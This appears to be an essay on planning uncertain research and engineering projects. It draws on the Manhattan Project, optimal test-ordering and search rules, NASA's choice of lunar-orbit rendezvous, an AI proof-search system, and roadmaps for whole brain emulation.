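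To save more time, Groves had engineers design and build production plants while the research behind them continued. The chemical company DuPont thought plutonium production unlikely to succeed by 1945 even if all went well, but on 1 December 1942 Groves told it to begin design and construction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day. Later that month Roosevelt approved the full programme on the basis of a report that itemised $500 million in spending. By the end of the war, Groves had spent about $2.2 billion on plants, towns and research. Gosling attributes repeated shutdowns and repairs during trial runs to the decision to skip pilot plants.

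### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944 the project had missed all its initial delivery dates. Neither gaseous diffusion nor electromagnetic separation had enriched uranium enough for a bomb, and the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico were still waiting for material to test.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, gave first priority to a bomb design called the gun, which his scientists expected to work with either enriched uranium or plutonium. He also had a small group work on a second design, implosion, as a backup, and an even smaller one on a fusion weapon that he did not expect to be ready during the war. In April the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in an earlier sample made in a particle accelerator. Further measurements gave the same result, and by July Groves and Oppenheimer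 had concluded that the gun would never work with plutonium. The project still lacked enough enriched uranium for the gun, and it now had no usable design for plutonium.

The sample came from a prototype reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which DuPont had designed and built while developing the main plant in Washington State. The prototype was one of the few intermediate steps the programme had not skipped. Without it, Los Alamos would presumably have learned of the problem from the full-scale plant, with less time to respond.

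By Lenfle's own account, scientists identified spontaneous fission as a possible problem early on, but they did not know how severe it was and could not measure it well until they had enough plutonium. Lenfle treats the episode as an example of unforeseeable uncertainty, but it seems closer to what De Meyer and colleagues call foreseen uncertainty. Oppenheimer also had a backup ready, partly because he distrusted plutonium. The project's best-known surprise is therefore a mixed example of unforeseeable uncertainty, though the project is still a good case for studying it because the scientists knew nothing about some other matters.

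### Three changes of plan

The project's leaders first brought back liquid thermal diffusion, a method they had rejected. Philip Abelson had continued to work on it for the Navy, and in June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before the uranium went to the other plants. Groves appointed a committee to look at Abelson's work, then gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The new plant drew its power from the station built for gaseous diffusion, and production began in early 1945. Groves could move this fast largely because the Navy had supported work on the method for four years after the uranium committee rejected it.

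The second change was to connect the separation plants. Until then, each process had been a candidate for doing the whole job. The production committee looked for the best order for using them, and had to consider several because it did not yet know how well gaseous diffusion would perform. At first, the thermal diffusion plant fed the electromagnetic plant directly, as did the gaseous diffusion plant once it started up. In February 1945 the committee expected the best sequence to be thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, and results in April confirmed this. Lenfle thinks that using the weaker processes to feed the electromagnetic plant very probably saved the uranium bomb.

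At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer moved most of the staff from the gun to implosion within two weeks. The uranium gun now needed mainly engineering, so some of its staff could be moved, while implosion still needed basic research. But on 18 July he wrote to Groves that the new measurements might have been misinterpreted. He said work specific to the plutonium gun should stop at once, but in a way that would let the laboratory resume it within the next month, with no more than a month's delay and no permanent loss of essential people or equipment.

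The team froze the implosion design at the end of February 1945 and tested it successfully on 16 July. In December 1942 Bush had told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The test came only about two weeks later than that forecast, although the project had missed its schedules for the separate parts. But this was one of several forecasts, and earlier in 1942 Bush had thought a bomb possible in 1944.

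### Combining approaches as well as choosing between them

In 1944, besides choosing between approaches, managers shifted people between them, added one that they had earlier rejected, and combined several that had been competing. Lenfle concludes that the usual picture of parallel development is incomplete. In that picture, all the approaches are known at the start, and the manager's job is to choose between them once he has enough information.

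Some of this fits the older theory better than Lenfle suggests. The move to implosion is an ordinary use of a backup. Adding thermal diffusion after other methods gave disappointing results resembles the mixed strategy, which runs a second round of trials if the first fails, although here the first round continued. Combining approaches is the real departure from the theory, because it changes the value of an approach that can't do the job alone.

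Suppose two independent separation methods each have a 40 percent chance of producing enough material. If they can only be used separately, building both gives a 64 percent chance of success, so the second method adds 24 percentage points. Now suppose that when both fall short, feeding the output of one into the other has a 50 percent chance of producing enough. The chance of success rises to 82 percent, and the second method adds 42 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model that counts only individual successes can undervalue a second approach. This is a reason to be cautious about closing a partly successful programme just because another is ahead.

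The project could combine the three uranium processes because they all produced the same material, at different levels of enrichment. One plant could take another's output without either changing how it operated. Lenfle compares this to modular products, whose parts fit together through agreed connections. The uranium and plutonium routes did not fit together in this way, so the project pursued both to the end. Two rival designs for a fusion reactor might share a magnet or a wall material, but a planner could hardly combine half of one reactor with half of the other.

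Adding, combining and dropping approaches also takes someone with a view of the whole project and the power to rearrange it. Groves and Oppenheimer had both, and the government's full support. Inside Los Alamos, responsibilities could change overnight, while a weekly meeting open to all staff scientists kept people informed of each other's work. If separate companies or laboratories had owned the uranium methods, each might have had good reason to keep claiming that its own method could do the whole job.

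### Experimenting without a theory

The staff moved to implosion had no known set of tests to run. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, compare the implosion work with the advice in Stefan Thomke's *Experimentation Matters* (2003), an influential book on how companies should organise experiments. They find that the Los Alamos scientists lacked theoretical knowledge, adequate instruments and an established organisation for the work.

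According to Gillier's own summary of *Experimenting in the Unknown*, scientists at Los Alamos ran their first tests simply to see what happened. Experiments usually help people choose between explanations or designs they already have. At Los Alamos, crude results suggested hypotheses, which led the scientists to alter the test, propose some theory and design further experiments. Theory and experiment developed so closely together that it was nearly impossible to say which came first. The laboratory also had to develop ways to measure plutonium's properties when it had only tiny quantities of it.

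*Experimenting in the unknown* (2015), an earlier version of the study by Gillier and Lenfle, called Thomke's principles poorly suited to such work. The published article is more cautious and discusses the conditions under which the principles apply. The implosion work does not fit neatly into the choice that Sommer and Loch modelled between parallel trials and learning, because Los Alamos ran several overlapping approaches to each question, partly to save time and partly because comparing them helped the scientists understand the problem.

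### One success in wartime

The Manhattan Project shows that managers can recombine approaches during a very uncertain project and still succeed, but not how often this works. Nelson and Lenfle both chose the case because it was famous, and its success had made it famous. Lenfle relies on published histories and says his analysis may lack empirical originality. Some of those histories also attribute thoughts to people who could not later confirm them. In *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (1965), the writer Stephane Groueff asked Conant about a passage in the official history. Conant said he remembered nothing about it and wondered how its authors knew. The wartime letters of Conant and Oppenheimer are better evidence of what the two men thought.

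Gosling reports that German scientists were hardly closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and that their government never formed a coherent strategy. But the United States also had far more industrial capacity to spare and was safe from invasion, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much difference its parallel approaches made.

Urgency and money matter more to the argument. Lenfle accepts that with more time the leaders would probably have done basic research before starting development. He argues that their unusual resources do not weaken his findings, because the resources let managers try a wide range of strategies that he could then study. This is a reasonable defense of the finding that approaches can be combined, but it gives little evidence about whether a normal budget could pay for enough approaches to make combining them likely. Lenfle and Loch, in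 *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, add that some successes of the 1940s and 1950s may not be repeatable with the same methods, because huge projects then served agreed national priorities and had fewer parties to satisfy. They still think some of the older techniques would improve modern projects.

People have nonetheless used the project as a model for other goals. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) observes that somebody calls for a new one almost every week, for goals such as curing cancer or developing solar power. The original had a narrower task than many of these proposals. Its planners did not know how much material they needed or how to make it, but they already understood why a bomb should be possible, which physicists had not understood ten years earlier. More money and more parallel plants helped them turn that understanding into a weapon,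 but a programme that still lacks the basic science may have nothing comparable to build.

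## What to test first and when to commit

Groves could pay for several methods at once and build factories while research continued. Most planners have less money, so they have to decide which test to run first and how much to learn before they build. In a few simple cases, Klein's advice to eliminate suspects cheaply can be stated as an exact rule.

### When every part has to work

Suppose a device needs two new parts, and the project is over if either fails. Testing part A costs 8, and A has a 0.9 chance of passing. Testing part B costs 20, and B has a 0.2 chance of passing. Testing A first costs an average of 26, which is 8 plus a 0.9 chance of spending another 20. Testing B first costs an average of 21.6, which is 20 plus a 0.2 chance of spending another 8. Starting with B costs less on average because B usually fails, and the team then doesn't need to test A.

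In general, the team should start with the part that has the highest ratio of failure probability to cost. The ratio is 0.1/8 = 0.0125 for A and 0.8/20 = 0.04 for B, so B should go before A. Suppose two neighbouring tests in a plan have costs c₁ and c₂ and failure probabilities q₁ and q₂. The expected cost of the pair is c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ if test 1 goes first and c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁ if test 2 does. The first is lower exactly when q₁/c₁ is greater than q₂/c₂. Swapping two neighbours leaves the expected cost of every other test unchanged, so a planner can keep swapping until the ratios run from highest to lowest. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits the result to Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969, who reached it independently in different contexts.

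The order of the tests doesn't change the chance that both parts work, which is 0.18, but it can affect whether the project is worth starting. If the tests are the only expense, a team breaks even when success is worth 120 if it begins with B, or about 144 if it begins with A.

The planner doesn't need exact probabilities. In this example, B should go first as long as its chance of failure is above 0.25. Tan and Nagarajan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, call it unrealistic to assume that such probabilities are known precisely, so they give the planner only a range for each one and look for the order with the lowest worst-case expected cost. They study the more general problem of determining whether at least *k* of *n* tests pass. If all the tests cost the same, their method finds a fixed order whose worst-case expected cost is at most twice the minimum. The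 problem is simpler when every part must pass. The expected cost is then highest when each part is as likely to pass as its range allows, so a cautious planner can apply the ordinary rule with the lowest plausible failure probabilities.

Some tests can't come first, however promising their ratio. Los Alamos could not measure reactor-made plutonium until Oak Ridge had a reactor to make it. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on such complications. Finding the best order is NP-complete when there are arbitrary constraints on which tests must wait for others, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is also NP-complete when the result of one test changes the odds on another, but a known method for that case keeps the cost of testing within four times the minimum.

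### Hardest part first

Astro Teller, the head of X, which Google founded to pursue speculative technologies, gives teams a simpler version of this rule, which is to attack the hardest part of a problem first. His example is a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Building the pedestal would look like progress, but it would be worthless if nobody could teach the monkey. In 2016 X closed Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but the team could not see how to make the fuel cheaply enough, soon enough, to compete with petrol, and a larger demonstration of the chemistry would not have solved that problem.

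This practice counters the common temptation to start with the easy parts, which give a team something to show its sponsor. But it ignores the cost of the test. If testing part A cost 2 instead of 8, its ratio would rise to 0.05, and starting with A would cost 20.0 on average, against 20.4 for starting with B. A team should first check a part that is almost certain to work if the check costs next to nothing. Closing projects early also produces errors that nobody sees, because X can't learn whether a project it closed would have succeeded.

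Teller's advice assumes that the team knows which part is hardest. In a 1995 *Harvard Business Review* article, Rita Gunther McGrath and Ian MacMillan proposed a way to find out, called discovery-driven planning. The planner starts with the profit that would make the venture worthwhile and writes a "reverse" income statement, which works backward to the sales and costs it requires. Suppose a company wants $10 million a year in profit from a new battery and expects to keep 20 percent of its sales as profit. It then needs $50 million in sales, or 10,000 batteries at $5,000 each, and can't spend more than $4,000 on each one. The company compares these figures with what competitors achieve, works out what operations it would need to meet them, and writes down every assumption.

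Discovery-driven planning then ties the assumptions to checkpoints and releases money as the project reaches each one. Each payment buys the right to continue, but not an obligation. McGrath and MacMillan thought conventional stage gates were unsuited to uncertain projects, and they expected managers to revise the plan as results came in. They also thought it unhelpful to judge such a plan by how closely the results matched its projections.

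All the listed assumptions have to hold, so the failure-to-cost rule suggests an order for testing them. Asking buyers about the price would probably cost the battery company far less than a trial production line, so it should ask them first unless the assumption about production cost is much more likely to fail. The weakness of this approach is that the list may leave out most of what goes wrong, as Circored's did.

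### When one success is enough

A team with several candidates for the same job needs a different rule, because one good result makes the other tests unnecessary. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, described the problem as a row of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown payoff, opening it costs a known amount, and the searcher finally keeps only the best payoff found. He showed that the searcher can give each box a single number, its reservation price *z*. Without discounting, this is the value that solves:

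cost = E[max(payoff − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average gain from opening the box for someone who already has a payoff of *z*. At the reservation price, this gain equals the cost of opening. The searcher opens the box with the highest *z* first and stops when the best payoff so far is higher than the *z* of every box still closed.

Suppose a risky option costs 5 to test and pays 100 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. A safe option costs 2 to test and pays 60 with probability 0.9.

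- For the risky option, 5 = 0.2 × (100 − z), so z = 75.
- For the safe option, 2 = 0.9 × (60 − z), so z ≈ 57.8.

The risky option should go first, although its expected net value is only 15 and the safe option's is 52. Starting with the risky option gives an expected total of 56.6, compared with 56.2 for starting with the safe one. Both plans end with the same payoff in every case, so the difference comes from how often both tests are run. A searcher who starts with the safe option will always test the risky one too, because even a payoff of 60 is below 75, the point at which testing the risky option stops being worthwhile. A searcher who starts with the risky option finds 100 a fifth of the time and can then skip the safe test, which saves 2, or 0.4 on average.

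In Weitzman's own example, a research department must decide which of two processes to develop first. Alpha saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, while omega saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha costs less, takes half as long, and has a higher average payoff, a higher minimum and less variance. The department should still start with omega, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If it could develop only one, it should choose alpha, so the project worth more on its own isn't always the one to try first.

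A box's place in the order depends on its chance of a payoff high enough to end the search. Spreading out its high payoffs moves it forward, but changing the payoffs below *z* has no effect. If a box yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, then z = R − cost/p. When all the boxes have the same R, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost. For parts that must all work, the rule is instead to start with the highest probability of failure per unit of cost.

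Real projects often combine the two situations. A fusion plant needs both a magnet and a wall material, and each may have several candidates. For such a two-layer problem, Ünlüyurt reports that the optimal plan is to test one part's candidates in the best order before moving on to the next part. With more layers, where the parts have alternative subparts and so on, settling one group at a time can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

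Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic. In his model, the searcher knows the odds and the costs, cares only about the average result, and opens one box at a time. The payoffs are independent, and no new boxes appear. A developer can't stop a test halfway if it is going badly, or collect anything from a finished project until the search ends. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change the answer. For example, if the department can afford only one development, it should choose alpha. If the payoffs are correlated, it may do better to start with the project that reveals most about the others, but Weitzman found no simple rule for that. He hoped the reservation price would still serve as a "rough planning guide".

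The rule also doesn't cover some approaches that work together. Olszewski and Weber point out in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that it excludes cases where the payoff depends on everything the searcher finds. The Manhattan Project's linked uranium plants were such a case.

### When planning ahead costs money

In Weitzman's problem, every box stays available at no charge until the searcher wants to open it. But a laboratory often has to reserve equipment, obtain permits or hire a team long before it can run a later test. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of preparing in advance to a search whose stages come in a fixed order.

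Their example is an oil company with up to three stages of exploration. Each stage costs 10 and has an even chance of finding a reserve worth 100. The company must also pay for access in advance, at a price of 10 for one stage, 25 for two or 45 for all three, and it can buy more access later. If it has finished two stages and already paid for the third, it should continue unless it has found something worth at least 80. If it has paid for only two, continuing costs another 10 for access, so it should stop if it has found something worth at least 60. With a find worth 70, a company that has paid for the third stage should therefore continue and one that hasn't should stop, even if both have seen the same results. This isn't the sunk cost fallacy, because the earlier payment has made the next stage cheaper.

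The best opening plan in the example is to pay for one stage and buy more if it fails, which has an expected value of 52.5, compared with 42.5 for buying two stages and 25 for three. This is largely because buying access one stage at a time costs 30 in total, while buying it all at the start costs 45, though Sonal and colleagues say that adding stages later typically costs more. In another version, where extensions are expensive enough, the company never extends its plan and on average stops before using everything it paid for. Broad plans also become more attractive when a stage has a realistic chance of an enormous payoff, because the company may want to continue even after a good result.

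### Deciding that a route is ready

Weitzman's stopping rule works when a test ends with a payoff that the searcher can keep. Early work on a hard research problem usually produces only a promising idea, and the team has to decide whether it is good enough to build on. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system with unusually explicit criteria for this decision. The system organises many runs of a language model into a long attempt at a proof.

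The system generates many candidate strategies in parallel. Each must include its central mechanism, the intermediate results it needs, the expected obstacle and a test that could refute it. Other runs of the model review the strategies for counterexamples, circular arguments and hidden assumptions. The system then merges groups of strategies, with their criticisms attached, until one remains.

This strategy goes to a *readiness gate*, where the model decides whether to stop exploring and divide the proof into sections. A route passes if it meets three conditions:

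- Its central mechanism is stable.
- Its unproved claims are precise enough to assign to particular sections of the proof.
- No missing step is likely to change the target or the structure of the argument.

A central claim may still be very hard to prove, as long as the strategy states it exactly and gives a plausible way to prove or check it. Under the gate's instructions, an obligation is major if resolving it could change the route or if nobody can see how to resolve it. Major obligations send the strategy back for more exploration, while minor ones get their own sections.

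The system can still abandon a strategy after it passes the gate. It works on independent sections in parallel, retries the ones that fail, and then checks the whole proof. A single fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approved it. After a rejection, the system repairs the draft if the strategy still looks sound and resumes exploration if it doesn't, keeping a record of what failed.

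Groves ordered the plutonium plant before anyone had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, so by this standard he committed too early. But he was also paying for other routes, and he thought delay more dangerous than waste. Colosseum loses only computing time when it waits or turns back, so its gate offers little guidance on how much proof to demand before building a factory.

Lin and colleagues report that the system contributed to five new research results, including one that reduced the amount of data needed to summarize a large matrix faithfully. In another run, it worked without internet access on the problem of how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach that an OpenAI model had already used to refute a conjecture of Paul Erdős. It also solved 218 of 222 competitive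 programming problems. The broadest mathematical test was TCS-Bench, an automatically graded set of 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science.

| Method | Theorems proved |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Colosseum | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Colosseum | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% |
| Choosing between the two Colosseum proofs | 71.0% |

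The best score came from running Colosseum with two different models and using critiques to choose between their proofs. At least one of the two proofs was correct for 77.3 percent of the theorems, close to the 79.3 percent expected if the models failed independently. Nelson's model predicts this benefit from a varied portfolio. The scores don't isolate the readiness gate's contribution, because Colosseum also adds parallel candidates, hostile reviewers and repeated repairs, and uses far more computation than a single attempt.

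A language model's judgement at the gate may be unreliable. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, concludes that these systems are strong at searching, drafting and coding but much weaker at validating results and rejecting weak directions. Colosseum's use of separate reviewers is one response to this problem. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that merging strategies can eliminate an unusual idea before the system has explored it properly. They suggest grouping similar strategies and developing each group separately, which has looked promising in informal trials.

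### When nobody knows the options or the odds

To use the ordering rules, a planner needs a list of parts or options and at least a rough probability for each. Early in a project, these probabilities may be little better than guesses. In the example with payoffs of 100 and 60, the risky option should go first only if its chance of success is above about 12 percent, and few people can reliably tell 10 percent from 20 percent for something nobody has tried. A planner who applied Weitzman's rule to the Manhattan Project would have got a different order each time the project's rankings changed.

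Tests can be wrong too. A prototype may fail because of a bad weld even though the principle is sound, or pass on a bench and fail in use. Ünlüyurt describes versions of the ordering problem that allow for such errors by penalizing wrong conclusions or letting the tester repeat a test. To use these versions, the planner still has to know how often the test is wrong.

Problems and options that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. In the missile example, nobody had listed the vibration problem, so calculating ratios would not have revealed it. This is a reason to run a rough test of the parts together early, even when every known part looks safe.

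Overlooking an option can also do much more harm than testing options in the wrong order. Testing the safe option before the risky one loses 0.4 on average, but a searcher who has never thought of the risky option gets 52 instead of 56.6, a loss of 4.6. A planner who suspects that the list is incomplete may therefore gain more from spending money on finding new candidates than on refining the odds for those already listed.

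## Working backwards from the goal

A planner can find new candidates by starting from the finished system. The planner states what that system must do, works out which functions it needs, and lists every known way to perform each one. Any function that nothing yet performs becomes a research task. A fusion power station, for example, has to confine very hot fuel, withstand neutrons, and replace the tritium (a rare form of hydrogen) that it burns. Engineers know several ways to confine the fuel, but nobody has yet run a reactor that makes as much tritium as it uses.

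Energy planners call working backwards from a goal "backcasting." This means asking what the goal requires, even if no present trend leads to it. Forecasting, by contrast, extends present trends to estimate what will be possible by a certain date.

The two approaches led to different proposals at NASA in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, most people at the agency thought that a space station was the logical next step once an astronaut had flown. Clinton Brown, who led a small theory group at Langley Research Center, started instead from the aim of beating the Soviets. As Hansen (1995) recounts in *Enchanted Rendezvous*, Brown reasoned that they had bigger rockets and would probably build a station first, so he favoured a Moon landing. In 1959 he assembled a group to study what that would take.

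### Choosing how to reach the Moon

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade. At the time of his request, the United States had made one piloted space flight, a fifteen-minute trip that did not complete an orbit. The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous* lists the three methods NASA considered for the mission, each of which required different research.

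| Mode | How it works | What engineers would have to develop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct ascent | One rocket sends up a spacecraft that lands whole, with the fuel for the trip home | A far larger rocket and a very heavy lander |
| Earth-orbit rendezvous | Several launches carry up parts, which join in Earth orbit; a large spacecraft then lands | Assembly in orbit and a very heavy lander |
| Lunar-orbit rendezvous | One launch sends everything to lunar orbit, and only a small lander goes down and comes back up | A separate lander and a way for two craft to meet near the Moon |

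The main argument for the third mode was that it saved weight. A rocket that ends with mass *m*, changes its speed by Δv and expels its exhaust at speed *u* must start with mass m·e^(Δv/u). If landing from lunar orbit and climbing back takes a total speed change of 4 km per second, and the exhaust leaves at 3 km per second, each tonne that makes the round trip requires e^(4/3), or about 3.8 tonnes, in lunar orbit, of which 2.8 tonnes is propellant. The heat shield and the fuel for the journey home are useless on the surface, so leaving them in orbit saves nearly three times their weight in propellant. William Michael of Brown's division did a more careful calculation in early 1960 and found that a "parking orbit" could save half or more of the total mission weight.

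Yuri Kondratyuk, a Russian rocket theorist, had described the essentials of the idea in 1916, and H. E. Ross, a British scientist, did so again in 1948, but the Langley engineers maintained that they knew of neither account. On the morning that Michael first showed his figures to Brown, a team from the Vought company arrived with a plan for a spacecraft built in separable modules, which relied on the same principle.

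John Houbolt, Langley's expert on rendezvous, became the mode's main advocate. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, recounts that on 19 May 1961 he bypassed the chain of command and wrote to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator. Houbolt complained that rocket development was in poor shape and that NASA had failed to see the need to develop rendezvous techniques. In June he presented his mode to a committee under Bruce Lundin, which ranked it second to last. On 31 October his own group issued a two-volume study, which Alessi, in *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?* (part 2), describes as a minority report. Houbolt wrote to Seamans again two weeks later.

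His opponents raised the serious objection that the crew could come home if a rendezvous failed in Earth orbit, but not if it failed in lunar orbit. Nobody had yet performed a rendezvous, so the argument depended partly on how hard people expected one to be. One Langley guidance engineer later said that his colleagues never thought it very complicated.

Lunar-orbit rendezvous, Houbolt's mode, was the worst on this count but the best on weight and the simplest in development and operating costs, which mattered a great deal with Kennedy's deadline approaching. On 7 June 1962 Wernher von Braun, whose rocket centre in Alabama had favoured Earth-orbit rendezvous, endorsed Houbolt's mode, and NASA adopted it that summer. Engineers now had to develop a small lander and a reliable way for it to meet the main ship in lunar orbit, but they no longer had to land the ship that would carry the crew home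 or build the giant rocket that direct ascent required.

Working backwards gave NASA clear options and a way to compare them. But Roger Launius, then NASA's chief historian, writes in the foreword to Hansen's study that organisational, economic and political interests also shaped the decision.

### A roadmap for emulating a brain

NASA's planners already understood the physics of reaching the Moon. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the same procedure to a goal whose basic science was still incomplete. They wanted to know what it would take to scan a particular brain and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. Their study, which they called a first draft, grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford.

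"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" starts by defining success at several levels. The lowest targets are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The higher targets are, in ascending order, a model that produces brain-like activity such as sleep and waking, one with the full behaviour and learning ability of the species, and one that is recognisably a particular individual. The roadmap sets aside whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person.

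The finished system needs three main capabilities. Scanning means preserving the brain, slicing it very thinly and imaging the slices. Interpretation means tracing each cell through the images, finding the synapses (the connections between neurons) and estimating how each part behaves. Simulation means running the resulting model with a virtual body and surroundings. Each capability divides into smaller ones, such as correcting distorted images or identifying cell types.

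How much of each capability emulation requires depends on how much of the brain's detail it must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules (level 1) to quantum physics (level 11). Emulation is practical only if a simple summary can replace the detail below some level, as an engineer can describe a computer's logic without tracking every electron. Without this property, which they called scale separation, whole brain emulation may be infeasible. In an informal poll, most workshop participants guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, while two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9.

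The table gives some of the estimates for a human brain running in real time. They are based on extrapolating two trends in the price of computing, one from supercomputers and a slower one from ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year when $1 million buys the processing power (faster / slower trend) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3: average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 / 2023 |
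| 4: individual neurons that fire | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 / 2042 |
| 5: electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 / 2068 |
| 6: level 5 plus chemical concentrations | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 / 2087 |
| 9: level 6 plus proteins and their locations | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063 / 2119 |

The level 5 figure, for instance, comes from 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, and 10,000 steps a second. Moving from level 4 to level 5 requires a quarter more memory but 10,000 times as much processing. Sandberg and Bostrom combined the two kinds of planning by working backwards from the goal to derive the requirements, then using forecasts to estimate when they could be met.

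For scanning, they assumed that each recorded point would cover 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. A human brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ such points. If a tenth of them needed full resolution, and 1,000 microscopes each used 1,000 electron beams reading a million points a second, the imaging would take about three and a half years. Such multi-beam microscopes were still under development in 2008. The existing method, which imaged each slice while it was still on the block, would have taken about 2,000 years to image 10 cubic millimetres.

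Sandberg and Bostrom also sorted the capabilities by who was likely to pay for them. The computer industry would make faster machines anyway, and ordinary research would support better microscopes. But few people outside the field had much reason to handle vast numbers of tissue blocks, scan at very high volume or automatically work out from an image how a neuron behaves. They concluded that these areas needed the most support.

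### How the requirements looked in 2025

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed the field seventeen years later, when mapping had advanced a great deal. Researchers had published complete connectomes, or wiring diagrams, of adult fruit fly brains, including a 2025 connectome of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord. They had also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish in enough detail to see synapses. The cost per reconstructed neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* to about $100 for recent zebrafish work.

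Mammals were much further behind. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons, and people had fully checked, or proofread, only about 2 percent of them. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion. PATHFINDER, a recent AI system, reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If that gain held for the whole brain, the proofreading estimate would fall to roughly $80 million to $250 million, about the same as for imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others still have to confirm the PATHFINDER result on different kinds of data.

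Neural recording improved about a hundredfold, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling rate, but nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, fast enough to catch every spike. The best coverage was about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, at rates that usually miss individual spikes. Scientists can preserve dead tissue and image it for years, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to limit recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future.

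Sandberg and Bostrom's slower trend in processing power proved quite accurate. It implied that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by about 2023. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, exceeded 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million. The faster trend put the same milestone at about 2008, when the Roadrunner supercomputer reached only 1.7 × 10¹⁵.

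Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast for memory was less accurate. They expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019. El Capitan has only about 5,400 terabytes, though its fast memory costs more than ordinary memory. It is about 42,400 times as fast as a leading machine of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed memory and communication between processors as requirements, but they expected the main constraints to be processing power and money for large scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the connections between chips were the main hardware limits for emulating mammalian brains.

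Data turned out to be an even bigger constraint. Sandberg and Bostrom asked in 2008 whether researchers could deduce a neuron's behaviour from a scan. They considered the question testable, but it was still unsolved in 2025. A study of mouse cortex did show that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, but a wiring diagram alone leaves many other properties undetermined. Sandberg and Bostrom also saw no obstacle in 2008 to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Models now reproduce some of its behaviours, but Zanichelli and colleagues still list a validated emulation as future work.

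No one yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so *Whole Brain Emulation* could name most of the right research tasks but not their size. The processing estimates for emulation levels 4 to 6 still differ by a factor of ten million. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says brain emulation has clearer milestones than AI, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed. These are easy to measure, but researchers can make rapid progress on both without knowing whether their models include the necessary details.

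Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting structural, molecular and activity data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details are essential, while developing cheaper technology for mammals. Starting with small animals tests the most doubtful assumption where testing is cheap, since a fly brain costs far less to map than a mouse brain. Even optimists consider human emulation a distant goal. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, for example, suggests that it is likely a few decades away.

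### Inventing the missing tools

When nothing yet performs a required function, the planner needs a way to search for possible solutions. Boyden and Marblestone (2019) describe in *Architecting Discovery* how they do this for neuroscience tools. They first look for a capability that many different experiments lack, rather than taking requests from individual scientists. They then work backwards from that class of problems and survey several fields for ways to solve it.

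Boyden and Marblestone organise the survey as a "tiling tree", repeatedly dividing the possible solutions into groups that don't overlap. Energy sources, for example, can be renewable or non-renewable, and renewable sources can be solar or non-solar. Asking what belongs in the non-solar group may suggest tidal energy. The final branches are projects that someone could check with a calculation or a small pilot study.

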